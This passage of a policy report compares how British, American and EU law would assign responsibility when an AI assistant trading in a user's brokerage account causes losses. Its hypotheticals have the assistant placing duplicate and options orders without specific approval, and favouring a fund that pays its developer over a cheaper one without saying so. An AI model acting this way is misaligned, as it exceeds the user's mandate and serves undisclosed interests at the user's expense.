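A summary of the draft AI AGENT Act from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) states that an agent with access to a user's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". The summary lists online personal finance among the intended uses.

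### The EU's AI Act and investment rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and stop them safely. It also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

These provisions probably do not cover the assistant in the example. The Act's list of high-risk uses in finance includes assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance, but not trading in a customer's investment account. The duties for listed uses also do not apply yet. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that the Act had created uncertainty about how the EU would treat agentic AI in finance.

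The user would not have the Act's oversight duties either, because its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The developer of the underlying model must document it, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Those assessments concern harms on a much larger scale than one person's trading losses.

Investment law is therefore more important. In a May 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services, ESMA reminded firms that their management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. Like FINRA's guidance, the statement covers investment firms' use of AI.

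Automatic copy trading is a closer comparison, and ESMA generally considers it portfolio management. An instruction like "Grow this $5,000" looks much like a mandate, and the assistant trades on it without further approval. By this reasoning, someone is managing a portfolio, but the developer can say that it doesn't offer an investment service, and the broker can say that it only carries out orders. ESMA wrote its briefing for firms that offer copying as a service, so it does not resolve the dispute.

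The rules on stopping an agent are also unclear. EU rules require investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. The user is not an investment firm, and a broker that passes on the agent's orders may argue that it is not itself trading by algorithm.

A new EU law on defective products also offers little help, because it covers injury, property damage and lost data, not purely financial losses. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. EU investment law requires the broker to check whether the user understands options, so the user would have a stronger claim if the broker had failed to do so.

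### The same loss under three regimes

| Question | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs authorisation? | The broker. Unsettled for the developer | The broker. Unsettled for the developer |
| Who must monitor? | The broker must monitor customers' outcomes | The broker has no general duty to monitor a self-directed account's investments | The broker must report some losses on leveraged positions but need not review suitability |
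| Who must be able to stop the agent? | The broker should have controls over its own systems. Unsettled for an outside agent | A broker with market access must have controls against oversized and duplicate orders | Unsettled whether the rules on algorithmic trading apply |
| Who pays for the duplicate order? | Possibly the broker | Possibly the broker, but its terms may prevent this | Possibly the broker, depending on national law |
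| Who pays for the options losses? | Usually the user | Usually the user | Usually the user |

The last two rows assume that neither company promised more in its contract. A developer that advertised its assistant as a safe way to invest could face claims over that statement in all three places, even if it needed no financial licence.

### The dispute over the developer

The FCA does "not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI" and prefers principles that focus on outcomes. The banking trade body UK Finance (2025) also argued against premature rules and said regulators should focus on points of uncertainty. An early rule might, for example, require customers to approve every order and leave them clicking through hundreds of requests.

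The best argument for the existing rules is that an assistant can't trade without an account, and in an ordinary brokerage account a regulated firm handles every order. The broker can limit losses without knowing how the model works. In the example, it could have prevented the entire $2,000 loss by rejecting the duplicate order and blocking options trades until the user specifically allowed the assistant to make them.

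The broker cannot protect the user from faults that appear only when someone compares the orders with the user's instruction or the developer's interests. Suppose a fund company pays the developer, so the assistant puts the $5,000 in that company's index fund, which is sensible but charges 1 percentage point a year more than an almost identical one. The user loses about $50 a year, and every order looks normal. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that developers are not required to disclose such conflicts.

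This problem could grow if people choose investments mainly through assistants. *FCA's Mills Review*, by the law firm Freeths, reports the review's expectation that competitive advantage will shift towards companies that control customer interfaces and data, which could include AI developers. Brokers would then carry most of the legal responsibility but have less influence over what customers buy.

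Some critics think the present law may already reach further than the FCA accepts. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, calls for serious scrutiny of the FCA's view that users of general-purpose AI receive no regulated advice. If a court agreed with the critics, some developers could need authorisation without any new legislation.

Requiring authorisation for every general assistant would be excessive, because most conversations about money involve no transaction. It would be better to require it only when a user lets an assistant choose and place orders without approval. The developer and the broker could both detect this if the broker made it a separate permission. The developer would then have to accept responsibility for following the user's mandate and disclosing conflicts of interest, while the broker would remain responsible for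 limits on the account.

Brokers could introduce part of this themselves by connecting only to assistants whose developers accept those duties by contract. But a broker with strict conditions might lose customers to one that accepts any assistant, so a voluntary arrangement would be weakest for the users who most want to trade without supervision.
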